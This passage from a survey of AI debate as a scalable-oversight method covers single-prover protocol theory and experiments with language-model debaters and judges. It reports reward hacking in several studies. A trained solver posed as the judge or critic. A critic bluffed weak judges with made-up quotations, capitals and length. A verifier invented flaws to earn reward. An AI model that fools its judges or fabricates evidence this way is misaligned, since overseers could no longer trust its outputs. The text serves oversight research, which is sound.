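2. Using Kilian's protocol, the prover shows that it knows a list with this root and that the plan, if given the listed answers, asks exactly the listed questions and ends in "yes".
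3. The referee picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the referee puts those questions to a person.
4. The referee accepts if all the answers match.

Step 2 doesn't involve an oracle, because the answers are already in the list. The plan is an ordinary program, so step 2 can use the methods that fail for oracles. Human judgment is needed only in step 3, where random checks are enough.

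### Checksums that fix the prover's list

A prover that could find hash collisions could cheat in this protocol. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. It replaces Kilian's protocol with an interactive proof of proximity, in which the referee reads only a few entries of a long list. Such a proof exposes a list only if the list differs from every acceptable one in more than a fraction ε of its entries. Robustness makes this sufficient, because when the conclusion is false, the true list differs by more than that from every list that supports the conclusion.

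Without a hash, the prover isn't bound to one list. This is harmless if the plan fixes all its questions in advance, because the referee can check the revealed answers with a person and have the prover show that the revealed questions are the right ones. But later questions may depend on earlier answers, as when doubts about a study lead to follow-up questions. Many lists of early answers are then close enough to the truth to pass, and a dishonest prover could switch between these lists, each of which can lead to different later questions.

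To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum of each batch of questions and answers. In a small example with seven yes-or-no questions, the prover writes the numbers of the questions answered "yes" in binary. Each digit of the checksum is 1 if an odd number of these have a 1 in that position, and 0 otherwise. If the yeses are at questions 1, 4 and 6 (001, 100 and 110), the checksum is 011. If the prover also answers "yes" to question 5 (101), the checksum becomes 110. The true list and the seven lists that differ from it in one answer all have different checksums, so three bits determine which of these eight lists the prover is using.

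This checksum is a weaker commitment than a hash, because anyone can work out that changing answers 1, 2 and 3 together leaves it the same. But it only has to distinguish between lists close to the truth, since the proof of proximity deals with the others. Chen and colleagues use longer checksums based on Reed–Solomon codes, and the length of these checksums grows with the number of wrong answers they must allow for. At ε = 1%, a list of a million answers could contain 10,000 wrong ones, so the checksums are long and the referee does much more work than in the version with hashes.

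### Oracles that are low-degree polynomials

Chen and colleagues' other result puts no condition on the computation, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field. The referee must be able to query the polynomial at any point of the field.

For example, suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 7, and a program asks it about 2 and then about 3. The prover encodes the questions as the polynomial *G*(*z*) = *z* + 1, so that *G*(1) = 2 and *G*(2) = 3, and the answers as *F*(*z*) = (*z* + 1)². It commits to both polynomials and proves that the program ends in "yes" given these answers. The referee then picks a random point, say *z* = 4. The prover reveals that *G*(4) = 5 and *F*(4) = 4, and the referee asks the oracle about 5. The oracle returns 4, the remainder when 25 is divided by 7, which matches *F*(4), so the check succeeds.

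If the prover had encoded a wrong answer, its polynomial would match the right one at most at two of the seven points. In a field with 2<sup>128</sup> elements, the chance of picking a matching point is negligible, even for a program that makes millions of queries.

One query is therefore enough even for parity. The impossibility proof does not apply because it requires two oracles that differ in a single answer, and distinct low-degree polynomials differ at many points, as Barbara and colleagues point out.

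The table lists the resources that Chen and colleagues' protocols require, omitting constant and logarithmic factors except in the number of rounds in the last row. The computation is a circuit of depth *D* that has an input of length *n* and contains ℓ questions. If questions depend on earlier answers, they form *d* successive levels.

| Condition | Soundness | Referee's questions to the oracle | Rounds | Referee's time |
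|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Statistical | 1/ε | *D* | εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n* |
| Robust, questions may depend on answers | Statistical | *d*/ε | *dD* | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust, questions may depend on answers | Computational | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + *n* |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | log *n* | *n* |

### What each side has to assume

Chen and colleagues are more concerned about debate's requirement that one of the two systems be truthful than about its other requirements for them. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that meeting this requirement depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A single-prover protocol doesn't need a truthful prover, because the referee rejects most false claims regardless of the prover's goals.

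But robustness is also an assumption, which the referee has to make before seeing any answers. Suppose a plan depends on whether most of 1,000 studies are favourable, and only 499 are. A prover can report 501 by changing two answers, and a referee that checks 200 studies misses both changes 64% of the time. For a majority vote, the referee could require a clear margin, as Li and colleagues do in their debate protocol, but it would then reject some true conclusions.

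Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces honest mistakes but doesn't stop a prover that chooses where to lie. If a conclusion depends on getting a yes to each of 1,000 questions, and 100 people answer each one, the prover can reverse one majority, and therefore the conclusion, by changing about 50 of the 100,000 answers. That is one answer in 2,000, compared with one in 1,000 without the repetition. Other kinds of redundancy might work better, and Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks redundancy can make robust.

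Li and colleagues make two further points in favour of debate. First, their own condition, a low block sensitivity ρ, covers more cases than robustness does, since an ε-robust computation has a ρ of at most about 1/ε, while some computations with a low ρ aren't robust. Second, if a plan involves 1,000 questions but its conclusion depends on the answer to just one of them, random checks will probably miss a lie about that one, while a debater can pick it every time.

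Li and colleagues also point out that Chen and colleagues' protocol needs an explicit circuit for the whole computation, fixed at the start. In their own debate protocol, Alice breaks down a claim only when Bob picks it. Chen and colleagues list the case where the referee has no description of the computation as another open problem. Li and colleagues call the two frameworks incomparable and don't claim that debate is better in every respect.

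When people's answers vary, debate needs its own stability condition, the Lipschitz condition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) keeps this condition in its study of their protocol. Debate has the clearest advantage when people answer consistently, the plan is explicit, and one wrong answer can change the result.

### Which tasks fit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use the example of checking a legal contract written by a language model, but this task suits debate much better than random checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose it because every passage matters, and they mention companies and governments that lost millions through misplaced commas. If one bad clause in 1,000 spoils a contract, a referee that checks 200 clauses at random misses it 80% of the time. A debater who has found the clause can point the referee to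 it. The same goes for a security review of a program, where one overlooked flaw may be enough for an attacker.

Robustness suits tasks that combine many judgments, none of which matters much. One example would be fitting a statistical model to 100,000 passages that people would otherwise classify by hand, if the model limits the influence of each passage and the result is clear. The referee wouldn't need a prover to estimate a plain percentage, because it could classify a random sample itself. A prover is useful when the plan's questions depend on earlier answers, or when getting from the answers to the conclusion takes a lot of computation.

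Low-degree oracles suit databases because any table of yes-or-no entries has a low-degree extension. Chen and colleagues give the web as a possible example. However, the extension's value at a random point can depend on every entry, so someone the referee trusts has to compute it. The operator of an archive could do this for a fixed copy of its data, but nobody could for the live web. People can't answer queries at random points either.

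A data source could instead sign its answers. Barbara and colleagues mention an earlier single-prover system for an oracle that combines random answers with digital signatures. The prover can then show that it holds a valid signature for every answer it used. This could work for a sensor or a stock exchange's price feed. It would save no effort with human judgment, since people would have to answer every question and sign each answer.

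Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols in practice. They call for experiments to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether the protocols can run efficiently.

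## Experiments with language-model debaters

The theory of debate assumes three things that must hold for debate to be useful for safety: the honest side wins more often than the dishonest one, a weaker judge can settle the point the debate comes down to, and the honest side's advantage survives as the debaters get better. Since 2023, researchers have tested these assumptions with language models and with people. Nearly all of their debates follow much looser rules than the protocols covered by the theorems. The debaters write free text, and the judge reads all of it and picks a winner, so nothing forces the dispute down to a single step. The results are evidence about the assumptions, but they can't confirm or refute the theorems.

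### Training a model with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments have only tried it on models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. One model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique of at most 150 words. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

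In the comparison runs, Alice faced the judge alone and learned to fool it, which researchers call reward hacking. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. With Bob included, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training Alice alone and training on correct answers. The gain of about two percentage points is small and comes from four runs with Bob and three without. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

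Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, he used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against Alice. Telling him to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, since he was rewarded only when Alice lost. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this behaviour because the finished product keeps only Alice's first answer. However, they worry that a word limit strict enough to prevent these tactics may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

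Bob's difficulty came partly from the judge. He learned to recognize whether a solution was right when Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. The rules may have made the judge harder to convince. In the cross-examination protocol, a debater loses for one wrong step. In this experiment, the judge rules on the final answer, which may be right despite a wrong step, so a judge who accepts Bob's criticism may still have to solve the problem.

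Kenton and colleagues also tried a judge that couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its answer under fifty words. Bob bluffed this judge, often with made-up quotations. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. Replies showed no benefit in early runs with the normal judge.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The early experiments gave debaters an advantage over the judge by hiding information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged debates about short stories they hadn't read. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge verified quotations. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert argues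 for an answer that is wrong half the time.

With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With AI experts, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a detectable difference. Judges rated how well the AI debaters engaged with their opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. The AI consultants were also bad at arguing for wrong answers, so an opponent had less deception to expose.

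A verified quotation is somewhat like a Merkle proof, since it reveals one piece of a text that neither side can alter. But the judge then has to weigh competing quotations, and no rule guarantees that the honest side can point to a decisive one.

Khan and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and selecting more persuasive arguments helped further. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters finding the relevant lines.

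Another 2024 study led by Kenton, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, programming, logic and image tasks, where the judge is weaker than the debaters but nothing is hidden from it. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that, without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

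### Debates in which the judge sees everything

This second setting is closer to refereed delegation, where the referee knows the program and the input. Elasky and colleagues studied it with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One model proposes a solution and a critic then agrees or disagrees with it, but neither is assigned an answer to defend. The judge decides whether the solution is correct, and the baseline is a consultancy without a critic.

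The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights recognizing right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change with debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
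| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The critics in these pairings were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked what the critics said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. So a weaker judge can settle a dispute, but only if it does some of the checking itself. The proved protocols require this check, since the referee always executes the disputed step.

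Five pairings are too few to be sure of the explanation. The three that benefited are also the most capable, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later write-up that adds mathematics, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also halved to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the results. In the pairings that benefited from debate, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Rounds matter in bisection because each one halves the dispute, whereas free-text rebuttals don't have to narrow it.

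### Human judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The experiments had 507 participants in total, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic.

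The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group's below-chance start weakens this result, because their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only made everyone guess. An earlier study of COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), doesn't have this problem, because its judges started above chance. Their accuracy went from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

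Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding brought no further improvement.

Language models made less reliable judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference.

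These experiments assign one debater the false side, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers. Assigning sides may itself affect who wins. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held. This advantage favours honest debaters when their beliefs are true, but it would help a sincerely mistaken model just as much. The same study found that when debaters took turns, judges favoured whoever spoke second.

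### Stronger debaters

If the honest side's advantage grows with skill, training debaters to win should make judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that it did on a reading comprehension task with AI judges. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. But debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that training would lead a model to choose the right one.

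*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, examined whether improvement in the proposer or in the critic matters. The group imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring the ones that did best with a weak judge. On programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic fixed this. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of task. A rebuttal from the proposer helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

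If an ordinary critic is enough, the competition that the theory relies on adds little. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, because in their early runs a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. A critic may need to adapt only after the proposer has learned a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge. Arcadia Alignment selects solutions one question at a time, so its proposer can't learn such a trick. The main experiment also used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

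These results don't show that the advantage keeps growing. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%. The most direct evidence against the third premise comes from *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that Elasky and colleagues also cite. It compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

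### An attempt at the recursive protocol

Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) came closest to a proved protocol. They trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. The debates were about claims on long texts, and a stronger language model stood in for the human judge. They started with a 1-billion-parameter model and later tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

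Neither Alice nor Bob learned to play the game. Bob's accuracy was about 60%, and the probabilities he gave in a published transcript were all close to one half, even though he could read the text. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and her average reward stayed near or below zero.

Guan and Hou's data don't support their broad conclusion that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to the way language models learn, and that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. Alice barely changed from the original model during training, so she never responded to the incentives. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 training steps, and the debates were too shallow to contain the obfuscated arguments the protocol is meant to handle. Bob's training also differed from the theory, because he learned from the stand-in judge's verdicts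 on his subclaims, whereas in the original game he gains only what Alice loses. The experiment does expose a practical obstacle, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a prover who can produce stable arguments, and these models couldn't produce coherent ones.

### Checking the critic's criticism

Bob's bluffing in Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggests rewarding critics only when the flaws they report are real. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to write mathematical proofs. Li and colleagues call the method debate-like.

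Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to read a proof, list its flaws and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to a human expert's, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. They then added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by an invented flaw can earn nothing.

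The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the model's reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up 24%. If the proof is worthless, the model can still receive 0.24 for explaining why the proof fails, but it receives nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect.

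For the hardest problems, the system kept 64 candidate proofs, revised them in response to criticism, and stopped once a proof passed 64 separate checks or 16 rounds had elapsed. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's assessments. The results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

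The method supports the premise that judging a criticism is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human graders entirely, and in spot checks their grades agreed well with those of the experts. The method doesn't test whether competition produces honesty, because the verifier is rewarded for being right and human experts supplied the first scores. It also doesn't protect against obfuscated arguments, since a proof counts as correct if all 64 checks miss its flaw.
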